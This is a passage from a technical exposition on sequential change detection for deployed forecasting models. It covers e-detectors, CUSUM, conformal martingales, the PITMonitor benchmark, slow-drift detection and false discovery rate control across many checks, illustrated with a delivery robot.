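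Shin and colleagues illustrated the detector with the points difference in each of the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games from 2010 to 2018. Their null hypothesis was that the team loses by at least one point on average, and they looked for a change to winning by more than one point on average. They assumed only that no game ends with a difference above 80 points. With A set to 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

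The actual ARL can be far above the bound. For the robot with A = 10,000 and a bet on 0.5, standard approximations for normal data give an ARL of about 13,400 for Shiryaev–Roberts and 143,000 for CUSUM. A CUSUM threshold of about 700 would be enough for an ARL of 10,000. An engineer can find such a threshold by simulation if the model specifies one exact distribution. When the threshold can't be found this way, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts, which never raises its alarm later than CUSUM does at the same threshold.

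### The shortest possible delay

In 1971 Gary Lorden asked how quickly a detector with a given ARL can respond. He measured the average delay in the worst case, over all dates of the change and all histories before it. As Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, explain in their tutorial, no detector with an ARL of at least A can have a worst average delay much below

ln(A) / D,

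when A is large. D is the information per observation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which is also the growth rate of the best bet. CUSUM attains this limit if the gambler bets on the right change, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure.

Detection takes longest when the change comes while the CUSUM statistic is at 1 or below, because the statistic then has the full distance to climb to the threshold A. That distance is the same whether the change comes in the first month or the tenth year. For the robot's shift of 0.5, D is 0.125, so A = 10,000 gives a delay of 9.21/0.125, or about 74 days. Raising A tenfold adds only 18 days.

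The formula holds in the limit of large A and overestimates the delay at ordinary values. In this example, a CUSUM with an ARL of exactly 10,000 needs about 49 days. The delay is shorter because, with one false alarm every A steps on average, the chance of one falling in a given window of d steps is about d/A, so the evidence inside the window needs to reach only about A/d.

Not knowing the means before and after the change, by contrast, lengthens the detection delay. In a preprint, *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) simulate a detector that is given neither mean. With A = 1,000 and a shift of one standard deviation after 500 steps, their detector took 17.3 steps on average, compared with 13.8 from the formula and 28.5 for an earlier method built from confidence sequences.

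### Two guarantees

An e-detector with threshold A limits how often false alarms occur. If the operator restarts it after each one, false alarms are at least A steps apart on average. Over an unlimited run, however, it will raise a false alarm with probability 1. The e-process of the earlier sections instead bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm. No monitor can have both a false alarm probability below 1 and a finite average run length (ARL), because runs that never raise an alarm make the average infinite.

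The stricter guarantee is compatible with restarts if the gamblers bring less and less money. Let the gambler who arrives at step t bring

wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)),

the same shrinking amounts as in the Bonferroni rule for an unlimited run. These add up to 1, so the combined fortune is a valid e-process, and a threshold of 20 limits the false alarm probability to 5% for ever. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, a preprint, treat both designs as one family. The total amount of money controls the probability of any false alarm, and the largest single contribution controls the ARL.

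The drawback is that a gambler who arrives late starts with little money. One who arrives just after step 2,500 starts with one unit divided by about 6.3 million. Her log wealth has to rise by ln 20 plus ln(6.3 million), or 18.6, which takes about 149 steps at 0.125 a step, twice as long as with A = 10,000. The table applies the same rough calculation to other dates.

| Monitor, with a bet on the right shift of 0.5 | Guarantee if nothing changes | Delay after 100 good steps | After 2,500 | After 25,000 |
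|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start, threshold 20 | false alarm probability at most 5% | 124 | 2,524 | 25,024 |
| Restarts weighted 1/(t(t + 1)), threshold 20 | false alarm probability at most 5% | 98 | 149 | 186 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, A = 10,000 | ARL at least 10,000 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, A = 50,000 | ARL at least 50,000; at most 5% in the first 2,500 steps | 87 | 87 | 87 |

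Weights that shrink more slowly help a little. Saha and Ramdas suggest weights proportional to 1/(t(1 + ln t)²), which cut the delay after 2,500 good steps from 149 to about 126. But no choice of weights stops the delay from growing with the length of the run. If a long run is divided into k equal windows and the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 5%, then in at least one window that chance is at most 5% divided by k. To catch a change reliably within that window, the monitor needs evidence of about 20 times k, which takes (ln 20 + ln k)/D steps. A longer run contains more windows, and Saha and Ramdas turn this argument into a lower bound that grows with the logarithm of the time horizon.

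In simulations, *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) also finds markedly longer average delays for detectors that bound the false alarm probability than for those that control the ARL. Whether the protection justifies the delay depends on how much harm a false alarm does. One false alarm every 10,000 days does little harm if it only sends a technician to look at a robot, so faster detection matters more. But if an alarm withdraws a model that many people depend on, the operator may want to keep the chance of ever doing so by mistake small.

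A high ARL alone does not rule out early false alarms, as the uncorrected monitor with its infinite ARL showed. An e-detector's chance of a false alarm in the first m steps is at most m/A, but for A = 10,000 this bound still allows a 25% chance in the first 2,500 steps. The monitor in the last row of the table limits this chance to 5% and takes 13 more steps to detect the change. Most of the remaining gap between 87 and 149 steps comes from protection against false alarms after step 2,500, which a robot that will be scrapped by then does not need.

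The review *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists three criteria for false alarm control: the average run length (ARL), the chance of a false alarm over the entire stream, and the chance of one within a fixed horizon. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) proposes a moving version of the third, which bounds the chance of a false alarm within any window of a set length, such as 30 days. This suits an operator who plans staffing by the month.

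### Ranks in place of a known distribution

All these bets take the model's stated distribution as the null hypothesis, so they also respond to a small permanent error that engineers measured before deployment and accepted. If the engineers want alarms only for changes, the null hypothesis is instead that the distribution of the errors stays the same, and they don't need to know what that distribution is.

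Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, test this through ranks. They rely on exchangeability, which means that reordering the observations does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from any fixed distribution are exchangeable. If the first n observations are, the newest is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n among them. With rank rₙ and a random number vₙ between 0 and 1, the conformal p-value is

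pₙ = (rₙ − 1 + vₙ) / n.

An observation that exceeds 95 of the 99 before it has rank 96 and a conformal p-value between 0.95 and 0.96. Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and uniform, like the probability integral transforms (PITs) of a correct forecast. The gambler can therefore bet on them with any density on [0, 1], and her wealth is the conformal test martingale.

Ranks become less sensitive to a change the longer it lasts, because observations from the new regime join the group against which later ones are ranked. A stated distribution does not have this drawback. For example, if the robot's errors shift by 0.5 after 100 stable days, the average conformal p-value first rises from 0.5 to 0.64. After another 100 days, half of the comparison group comes from the new regime, and the average has fallen to 0.57. If the monitor does not raise an alarm before the effect fades,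 it may never raise one.

A conformal test martingale can also be slow to detect a change that comes late. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which the detection delay is at least about 9% of the time before the change. In their simulations of a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, restarting cut the median delay by a factor of up to about 350.

They also show that restarting the wealth is not enough. If a mixture martingale has run since the first day, dividing its current value by its value on each earlier day gives conformal versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts with a valid ARL. But during the stable period the mixture's weight shifts towards bets that suit stable data, and those bets still dominate when the data change. In a constructed example, the delay then grows like √A instead of ln(A). They fix this by using a fresh mixture for every new start. For independent observations,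 they prove that a version that also learns how to score the data attains the optimal delay in the limit, for both guarantees.

### PITMonitor

Farran's PITMonitor applies this approach to the calibration of a deployed model. Each forecast and its outcome give a PIT, each PIT gets a conformal p-value from its rank among all PITs so far, and a histogram of the past p-values supplies the next bet. With eₜ as the payout at step t, the wealth follows

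Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1/(t(t + 1))), with M₀ = 0.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with the shrinking contributions described above, so a threshold of 20 again limits the false alarm probability to 5%.

PITMonitor's null hypothesis is that the PITs are independent draws from some fixed distribution, which need not be uniform. A model that stays equally overconfident satisfies this hypothesis, so PITMonitor tests for a change in calibration, while the tests of Arnold and colleagues check whether the model is calibrated. An operator who needs to know both has to run both monitors. PITMonitor can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, so the operator has to compare the PIT histograms from before and after the change to see whether calibration got better or worse.

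The method needs no clean reference period, which Farran counts as an advantage, but a fault present from the first day becomes the reference. A fault that appears soon afterwards is hard for any method to detect, because there is little fault-free data to compare it with. A bound by Saha and Ramdas implies that if the robot's errors shift by 0.5 after only five days, no monitor that tests stability with a 5% false alarm probability can detect the change in more than 44% of runs, however long it waits.

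### The benchmark

Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, an artificial data stream for comparing drift detectors. A neural network, trained on 10,000 steps, forecast each outcome with a normal distribution and was well calibrated before the change. Each of the 10,000 test streams had 2,500 steps before the change and 2,500 after it. In one scenario, everything changed at once. In another, the old and new regimes mixed for 500 steps. In the third, the change affected only part of the input space and spread in three stages. The other detectors came from river, an open-source library, and used their default settings. The table shows five of the eight detectors, with mean delays in steps.

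| Detector | False alarm before the change | Delay, abrupt | Delay, gradual | Delay, local | Local changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 | 96.2% |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 | 99.1% |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 | 52.5% |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 | 22.0% |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 | 0.4% |

PITMonitor's false alarm rate stayed within its guaranteed limit of 5%. For both PITMonitor and ADWIN, the false alarm and detection rates add up to 100%, so each method detected the change in every run where it had not already raised a false alarm. The delays cover only these successful runs, so the Page–Hinkley delay is meaningless as a measure of speed because it comes from the 0.4% of streams without an earlier false alarm.

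On these streams, ADWIN did better than PITMonitor on every measure. It had fewer false alarms and detected the local change in 115 steps, compared with 1,919 for PITMonitor. The last of the three evenly spaced stages begins around step 1,667, so PITMonitor typically gave no alarm until the change had fully spread.

ADWIN's 0.9% false alarm rate was observed over 2,500 steps and is not guaranteed. At that rate, the probability of a false alarm would pass 5% after about 14,000 steps, whereas PITMonitor's limit holds for a run of any length. The default settings also happened to suit ADWIN. Page–Hinkley is a variant of CUSUM, and its 99.6% false alarm rate is due more to an unsuitable threshold than to the method. An operator with sound historical data could tune either detector, and could simulate how ADWIN behaves over the planned lifetime. Farran argues that PITs can also reveal a model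 that becomes overconfident while its accuracy stays the same, which detectors that track the size of errors may miss, but none of the three scenarios isolates such a case.

The benchmark is less informative about modest changes after a long stable period. PITMonitor restarts its wealth but not the histogram it uses to bet, which is the weakness Bhattacharyya and Ramdas describe. At the average alarm in the abrupt scenario, the 77 new p-values make up only 3% of the histogram. An alarm that early suggests the change pushed most PITs to the ends of the scale. For a shift of 0.5 standard deviations after the same 2,500 steps, PITMonitor's delay would be well over a thousand steps by a rough calculation, compared with 149 for the gambler who knows both the model's distribution and the shift. Farran lists late changes among the method's limits and suggests fewer bins or a periodic reset of the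 histogram.

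## How slow drift escapes notice

Many changes are gradual. As the delivery robot's wheels wear down and traffic in its district grows, its rounds take slightly longer every week. A monitor can miss such drift because each observation carries little information about it, because the monitor's reference data drift too, or because the model keeps updating to fit the change. Having little information per observation only delays the alarm, but drifting reference data or an updating model can hide the drift for as long as it lasts.

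### A rise of one thousandth per step

Suppose the robot's standardised forecast errors have a mean of 0 until the drift begins, and that the mean then rises by r = 0.001 per step. At step t of the drift the mean is rt, so even a gambler who knows the ramp exactly gains only (rt)²/2 in log wealth on average. Her gains add up to about

r²t³/6,

which reaches ln 20 after about 262 steps if she starts betting when the drift starts. By then the mean has risen to 0.26. If it had jumped to 0.26 at once, she would have needed only about 87 steps. The first 100 steps of the ramp supply less than 6% of the evidence she needs.

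She will not know the starting date, so she needs a change detector. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, carry Lorden's bound over from abrupt changes to ramps. If the average run length (ARL) must be at least A and A is large, no detector can have a worst average delay much below

(6 ln(A) / r²)^(1/3),

and their own procedure attains this limit. For A = 10,000 and the robot's drift, the formula gives 381 steps. If several sensors drift, r² becomes the sum of their squared slopes, so eight sensors with the same slope halve the delay. In simulations with 100 sensors, ten of them drifting, the average delay fell from 54 to 13 steps when the slope rose from 0.01 to 0.09. That is a factor of 4.25, and the formula predicts 4.33.

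*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends this to changes of almost any shape. The shortest possible delay is roughly the time the accumulated information takes to reach ln(A). Stricter false alarm control therefore adds little delay when a change keeps growing. Raising A from 10,000 to 100,000 adds 25% to the delay for a constant shift but only 8% for a ramp. For a change that grows exponentially, the delay increases only with the logarithm of ln(A). The paper applies a detector of this kind to daily COVID-19 cases in three parts of the United States, starting in mid-June 2021. The detector signalled a new wave in all three around late July.

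### A model that keeps up with the drift

These delays assume a fixed model. Suppose the model instead re-estimates the mean from the last 50 observations before every forecast. Those observations are about 25 steps old on average, so the forecast is too low by only about 0.025. A gambler who bets on exactly this bias gains 0.025²/2, or 0.00031, per step. Ignoring the noise in the model's estimates, she raises the alarm after about 9,600 steps, when the true mean has moved 9.6 standard deviations.

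Drift is harder to detect when the model learns faster, because the model lags less behind it and the detection time grows with the inverse square of the lag. With a window of 10 observations, detection takes about 240,000 steps. Cao and colleagues warn against a similar mistake in preparing data. Subtracting each reading from the next makes the drift harder to detect, even though it turns the ramp into a constant shift, because the shift is only 0.001 and the variance doubles. A betting test that treats the differences as independent would need about 12 million steps.

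A CUSUM chart with standard settings can miss the remaining bias. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes a common version, which subtracts half a standard deviation from each deviation, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the total reaches four. By a standard approximation, this chart raises an alarm about every 170 steps, whether the bias is 0 or 0.025.

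Updating can also hide an abrupt change. If the mean jumps by 0.5, the model with the 50-observation window catches up within 50 steps. Its errors during that time provide total evidence of only about 2.1, compared with the 3.0 needed for a wealth of 20. Even a gambler who knows the jump and how it will fade reaches 20 in fewer than half of all runs, and once the model has caught up, its errors provide no more evidence of the jump. Liang and colleagues' theory covers fading changes only if the information per step shrinks more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of steps since the change. It doesn't cover this case, because the information falls to zero within 50 steps.

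### A reference that drifts too

Some monitors compare new data with older data that may already have drifted, instead of with the model's forecasts. Suppose a monitor compares the average of the last 50 errors with the average of the 50 before them. Under the ramp, the two averages differ by 0.05, while the standard error of the difference is 0.2. The expected difference stays at 0.05 however long the drift continues, so each comparison is no more likely to detect it in the tenth year than in the first month.

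A reference that includes the whole past works better, but slow drift still shifts it. If the drift started when the record did, the newest observation differs from the past average by only half the total drift. Ignoring estimation noise, this lengthens the gambler's wait from 262 to about 416 steps. If the drift stops, the past average slowly moves toward the new level. This is one likely reason for PITMonitor's delay of nearly 2,000 steps when the change spread in stages.

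Browne's 2022 preprint, *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, describes the same problem in Bayesian detectors that estimate the old state while they look for a new one. The estimate of the old state absorbs early data from the transition. In 30 simulated runs, the mean fell by four standard deviations over 100 steps. A model designed for gradual change detected the onset after 22 to 23 steps on average, and a standard Bayesian changepoint method took 53 to 61.

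A third model in the same test was given the exact means before and after the transition but assumed an abrupt jump between them. It took 60 to 65 steps to detect the change, although its reference could not drift, because a bet on a jump of four standard deviations starts to gain only when the mean has moved by two, at step 50. Browne's comparison thus combines two separate handicaps, the drifting reference and the bet on an abrupt jump. It also favours the gradual model, which was given a slope within about 10% of the true one.

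### When absorption does harm

Absorption is harmless if people use the model only for its next forecast. The updating model's bias of 0.025 would be too small to matter to a dispatcher, whereas a model that never updated would be off by one standard deviation after 1,000 steps.

Slow drift does harm when someone still relies on a conclusion drawn from an earlier version of the model. Suppose a verifier checked at deployment that the robot's battery lasts four standard deviations longer than the average round, so that it fails on about one round in 30,000. After 1,000 steps of drift, the margin is three standard deviations and the battery fails on one round in 740. After 2,000 steps, it fails on one in 44. The updated model gives these probabilities correctly, but nobody sees them unless the verifier runs again. Dalrymple and colleagues' safety proofs have the same weakness.

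A model that adapts to slow drift also does harm when only the sensor is drifting. If a robot's odometer reads a little lower every day, the model will learn to match the faulty readings, and its predictions of the robot's position will be poor. Comparing its predictions with the same odometer cannot reveal this error, so the operator needs a second, independent measurement.

### Keeping an old version for comparison

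When a model keeps updating, its estimates show drift that its errors no longer reveal. After 1,000 steps, the mean estimated from 50 observations has moved by about 1, with a standard error of 0.14. An operator can therefore learn a lot about the drift by tracking the estimates, as in the fluctuation monitoring of Chu and colleagues.

A more general remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model as it was when people last checked its safety, and to test its forecasts alongside the current model's. An alarm from the frozen copy means that conditions no longer match those under which the earlier conclusions held, even if the current model predicts well. A later section describes an experiment in which a frozen model kept the clearer signal.

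*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of models that run alongside physical systems, describes a related arrangement in which an idle copy adapts to new data while the live copy makes decisions, and the update goes live only after validation. Validation exposes the drift only if it covers the old safety limits as well as recent predictive accuracy, because an updated model will usually pass an accuracy test.

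Running a second model takes computing time, and the frozen copy also responds to changes that engineers have already accepted. They will want to replace it from time to time, but if they do so every 100 steps and start a new bet each time, each period provides evidence of only 0.17, and the drift can again continue unnoticed. At each replacement, they should also compare the new copy with the original.

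The frozen copy also has small errors, which engineers can tolerate by turning it into a robust model that allows for any bias up to a set limit. With a limit of 0.1, the gambler who knows the ramp starts to gain only after 100 steps, and she raises the alarm after 362 steps instead of 262.

The 2024 paper *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* describes a different approach, in which the model absorbs a change only after a CUSUM detector has found it large enough for long enough. The system then resets its baseline to the average of recent errors. An engineer can therefore see and review each adjustment, but forecasts stay biased until the detector responds.

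### Choosing the bet

With a frozen reference, the shape of the bet has little effect on the detection delay. The table gives approximate delays for the drift of 0.001 per step and a threshold of 10,000. Each CUSUM uses a bet on a constant shift, which gains on average only once the accumulated drift exceeds half that shift.

| Bet | Step at which the bet starts to gain | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
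| Constant shift of 0.0625 | 31 | 574 |
| Constant shift of 0.125 | 63 | 446 |
| Constant shift of 0.25 | 125 | 396 |
| Constant shift of 0.5 | 250 | 442 |
| Constant shift of 1 | 500 | 636 |
| The exact ramp | 1 | 381 |

A well-chosen constant bet takes only 15 steps longer to detect the drift than a bet that follows the exact ramp. Cao and colleagues also found little difference in delay between their ramp detector and one designed for constant shifts. But the ramp detector was much better at estimating when the drift began, which helps an engineer look for the cause and decide which past conclusions to recheck.

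Ramp bets also take more computation. Liang and colleagues show that the CUSUM statistic for a growing change can no longer be computed from its previous value alone, because each possible starting date requires a different bet today. They therefore consider only starting dates within a recent window. A short window saves memory but can miss small changes. For example, if the drift levels off at 0.2, any 200 steps provide log evidence of at most 4, while a threshold of 10,000 requires 9.2, its natural logarithm.

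If the size of the drift is unknown, the operator can average the five constant bets in the table, as Shin and colleagues do with their e-detectors. The small bets respond to slow drift and the large ones to sudden jumps. Averaging lowers log wealth by at most ln 5, or about 1.6, relative to the best of the five bets. This raises the detection delay from 396 to about 419 steps for the ramp, and from about 18 to 22 for a sudden shift of 1. All five bets concern the mean, so none tests for a change in the spread of the errors. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a system with only one detection method has unknown blind spots.

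### What silence rules out

A monitor that never raises a false alarm may also be unable to detect real drift. The preprint *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five common detectors on census data in which the recorded ages gradually rose by 5 to 20 years over ten days. One of them, maximum mean discrepancy with default settings, raised very few false alarms but detected almost none of the drift. When it raised no alarm, an operator relying on it alone would have had no reason to doubt the data.

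The absence of an alarm becomes informative once the operator knows what drift the monitor would have caught. Wang and Xie note that a designer can build a detector around the smallest change that matters. The operator can then state how fast a drift must be for the monitor to detect it with, say, 90% probability by a given date. The next table gives these speeds for a frozen reference, a threshold of 10,000 and a bet on the right slope. The figures are approximate and allow for random variation, so they are stricter than the average delays above.

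| Time since the drift began | Smallest rise per step caught in 90% of runs | Bias by that time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 0.061 | 1.8 |
| 90 steps | 0.012 | 1.1 |
| 365 steps | 0.0014 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.0003 | 0.32 |

A year without an alarm is thus good evidence against a drift of 0.0014 per day that began a year ago, but weak evidence against a drift of 0.01 per day that began last month. The reference matters even more than the start date. If the errors of the model with the 50-observation window trigger no alarm over 1,000 steps, we can rule out only rises above about 0.005 per step, more than fifteen times the value in the table.

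A confidence sequence for the frozen copy's average error gives the operator a range for the drift whether or not there has been an alarm. With the normal mixture from earlier, the range after 1,000 steps is the average error plus or minus 0.114. Under the ramp, that average is 0.5, so the range runs from about 0.39 to 0.61. The range stops including zero after about 363 steps, later than the 262 for a gambler who knows the ramp. If the range still includes zero after 1,000 steps, the average bias is at most about 0.23, with the usual 95% confidence. But the current bias can be larger, and under a steady ramp it is twice the average.

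The preprint *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) shows why such statements should specify the time since the drift began. Hong trained neural world models for four simulated walking or running robots, then added a steadily growing error to the robots' velocity readings. The detectors compared the world model's prediction errors with those from a clean period. In every environment, the detection rate rose sharply from near zero to near 100% as the drift got faster. Hong describes slower drift as absorbed into normal variation, but each run ended at most 700 steps after the drift began. The error was still growing, so a longer run would probably have revealed slower drift. For the ideal monitor in the table, doubling the time lowers the smallest detectable slope by a factor of 2.8.

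The statement should also name the shape of the drift. None of Hong's detectors responded to an error that rose and fell in a regular wave. The preprint attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling out, but the detectors used squared errors, which do not cancel in this simple way. The comparison with a steadily growing error is also uneven. At a setting of 0.01, the wave never exceeds 0.01, while the growing error can reach 7 by the end of the run.

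Even a detectable drift may cause harm before the alarm. In Hong's one-legged robot, a drift of 0.05 per step led to a fall after 25 steps on average, and no detector responded in time. The robot was already fragile and fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift, but the result shows that an operator has to compare the detection delay with the time to harm.

Late outcomes lengthen that delay. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while monitors that tracked only its inputs gave no reliable signal. A detector that used the true outcomes could respond, but it raised no alarm during the simulation when those outcomes arrived a month late. The simulation covered only about 34 days, so by the end this detector had seen outcomes from just the first few days of the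 drift.

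## Running many different checks at once

The delivery robot's engineers will probably use several monitors. They may test whether the forecasts are calibrated, whether very long rounds are as rare as the model claims, whether the forecasts hold up in every district, and whether the battery and traffic parts of the model still fit. Suppose they run twenty independent monitors, each with an average run length (ARL) of 10,000 days. Together, the monitors raise a false alarm about every 500 days. In general, K such monitors with an ARL of A raise a false alarm about every A/K steps. A company that runs the same twenty checks on a thousand robots has 20,000 monitors and should expect two false alarms a day.

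If the checks depend on one another, the long-run number of false alarms stays the same, but the alarms tend to arrive in clusters. For example, one very long round can set off the checks on calibration, on long rounds and on its district on the same evening.

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes two tasks. In the first, one event affects many data streams, and the operator only needs to know quickly that something has happened. In the second, the streams change separately, and the operator has to decide about each one. The second task needs error measures that count false alarms across all the checks.

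### Three ways to count false alarms

Suppose a report names R checks as failed, and V of these are false alarms. There are three common error measures.

| Measure | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Family-wise error rate | probability that V is at least 1 | Can the operator trust every name in the report? |
| Expected number of false alarms | mean of V | How many needless inspections will the report cause? |
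| False discovery rate (FDR) | mean of V/R, counted as 0 if R = 0 | What share of the inspections will be needless? |

Suppose the company's monthly report correctly lists 38 failed checks and also includes two false alarms on average. If the number of false alarms follows a Poisson distribution, the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false alarm, is 86%. The false discovery rate (FDR) is about 5%, which a maintenance team may find acceptable.

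The false discovery rate (FDR) never exceeds the family-wise error rate, which never exceeds the expected number of false alarms. If there is no misfit for any check to find, every alarm is false, so the FDR equals the family-wise error rate.

### Is anything wrong?

Suppose three of ten checks of the robot's model produce e-values of 150, 120 and 70, and the other seven each produce 1. The simplest way to test whether anything is wrong is to average them, which gives 34.7. The average of e-values is itself an e-value however they depend on one another, so the operator can raise a global alarm at the 5% level when the average is at least 20, as it is here.

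Averaging e-values works well when a few checks have strong evidence, but poorly when many have a little. Ten e-values of 3 average 3, whereas their product is 59,049. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) explains that multiplying is valid if each e-value still has a mean of at most 1 once the earlier ones are known. Checks that use the same outcomes rarely meet this condition.

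Averaging also delays the alarm if only one check has failed, because that check's e-value has to reach almost 200 by itself. In the earlier example, where a shift of 0.5 gave a growth rate of 0.125, this would take about 42 days, compared with 24 days for a single check with a threshold of 20.

### Which checks failed?

A global alarm doesn't identify which checks failed. The e-value version of the Bonferroni correction, e-Bonferroni, does this by flagging every check whose e-value reaches K/α, where K is the number of checks and α is the error level. For ten checks at the 5% level, the threshold is 200. If the model fits on a given check, that check's e-value reaches 200 with probability at most 0.5%, so the expected number of false alarms across all ten is at most 0.05. In the example, e-Bonferroni flags no checks.

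Wang and Ramdas propose the e-Benjamini–Hochberg rule (e-BH), which adapts to e-values a p-value procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995 together with the FDR. The rule sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least K/(αk), and flags the k checks with the largest e-values.

| Rank k | e-value | Threshold 200/k | Reached |
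|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 200 | no |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | yes |
| 3 | 70 | 66.7 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 50 | no |

The remaining e-values of 1 are also below their thresholds, which fall to 20 at rank 10. The largest rank at which the e-value meets its threshold is 3, so e-BH flags the top three checks. These include the check with an e-value of 150, even though it is below the threshold in its own row.

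Whenever e-BH flags a check, the average of all the e-values is at least 1/α, so the global test raises an alarm too. But the global test can also raise an alarm when e-BH flags nothing. This happens if the three large values are replaced with 150, 90 and 60, which makes the average 30.7. The operator then has good evidence that some part of the model is wrong, but not enough to tell which part.

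Real failures lower the threshold for all the other checks, so the choice of checks matters. Suppose the engineers add ten checks that they already know will fail, each with an enormous e-value, bringing the total to twenty. The threshold at rank 11 is then 400/11, or about 36, so a sound check that reaches 40 by chance now appears in the report. The FDR is still at most 5%, but the report is less reliable about the checks the engineers were unsure of. They should therefore leave known faults out of the set.

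### Why the checks may depend on one another

The proof that e-BH controls the FDR takes only a few lines. If the rule names R checks, each of them has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), which means that

1/R ≤ αE/K.

Each false alarm adds 1/R to the false share of the report. This share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the sound checks' e-values. Each of these e-values has a mean of at most 1, so the FDR is at most α times the proportion of sound checks. If α is 5% and seven of the ten checks are sound, the bound is 3.5%.

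The argument uses only the mean of a sum, which does not depend on how the terms are related. The original procedure for p-values also needs the p-values to be independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. Under other kinds of dependence, the FDR can exceed its target by a factor of up to about ln K, as *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) notes. The standard correction divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 2.93 for ten checks. If the engineers converted their e-values to p-values (1/150, 1/120 and so on) and applied this correction, they could no longer flag any of the three checks.

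*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the actual FDR of e-BH is often far below the target, which reduces its power. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* cites a proof that every procedure that controls the FDR is a form of e-BH with suitably chosen e-values, so the gap comes from the e-values rather than the rule. A designer who knows how an e-value behaves when nothing is wrong can sometimes multiply it by a factor above 1 without losing the FDR guarantee.

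Designers can also give more weight to the checks that matter most. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the proof only requires the means of the sound checks' e-values to add up to at most K. The engineers could therefore multiply the e-value for collisions by 5.5 and the other nine by 0.5, since the ten weights add up to 10. An e-value of 37 would then be enough to flag the collision check on its own, while any other check would need 400.

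### Information from the other checks

An operator usually looks at all the checks to decide when to write a report. The e-value of each sound check must therefore have a mean of at most 1 even if the stopping time depends on the other checks. An e-process that is valid when the stopping time depends only on its own data may not meet this requirement.

*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026, preprint) gives an example in which one stream shows today what another will show tomorrow. Suppose a traffic feed reveals a robot's forecast error a day in advance. The bet exp(0.5x − 0.125) on the error x is fair for anyone who knows only the past errors. An operator who also sees the feed can keep betting as long as tomorrow's error will increase the wealth, then stop and report on the evening before the first loss. The mean wealth is then about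 1.5 instead of 1, and a rule that stops later can raise it further.

An alarm from this check alone at a wealth of 20 would still be safe, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the wealth ever gets that high, whatever other information the observer has. The problem affects averages and e-BH, which also use e-values that have not reached their own alarm thresholds.

To avoid it, each day's bet has to be fair given everything all the checks have recorded so far. This condition can fail even when none of the sensors is unusual. In the earlier example of a forecast that ignored the weather, the PITs were independent and uniform, so a bet on them was fair given the past PITs. But if another check records tomorrow's weather forecast, the operator can guess whether the next PIT will be high or low and time the report accordingly.

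The condition allows checks to be correlated on the same day. Dandapanthula and Ramdas consider streams of normally distributed errors with unknown correlations between them. Bets on the separate streams remain valid as long as each stream's variance is known and its mean, given the whole past, is zero until it changes. They also describe a bet that returns 1.5 after a positive error and 0.5 after a negative one. This bet requires only that the error distribution be symmetric around zero given the past.

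### A finite run length makes the worst-case FDR 1

*Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) extended the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to data that arrive over time. Like Wald's test, the extended procedure ends each stream's test by rejecting or accepting the null hypothesis, which suits a clinical trial better than a deployed model. Most detectors designed to keep running guarantee a finite average run length (ARL).

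Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that a finite average run length (ARL) conflicts with control of the false discovery rate (FDR). If the ARL is finite and nothing ever changes, a first alarm is certain to come eventually. An operator who writes a report at that moment lists only false alarms, so the report's FDR is 1. This holds whether the first alarm takes 100 days or 10,000 on average.

A monitor can have a low false discovery rate (FDR) at every step chosen in advance but a high one at its first alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams in which nothing changed and monitored them with an older method by Axel Gandy and F. Din-Houn Lau, which applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to p-values from CUSUM charts. The estimated FDR was 5.1% at step 100, 5.4% at step 200 and 4.7% at step 400, close to the target of 5%. At the first alarm within 400 steps, it was 91%.

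### Reports on fixed dates

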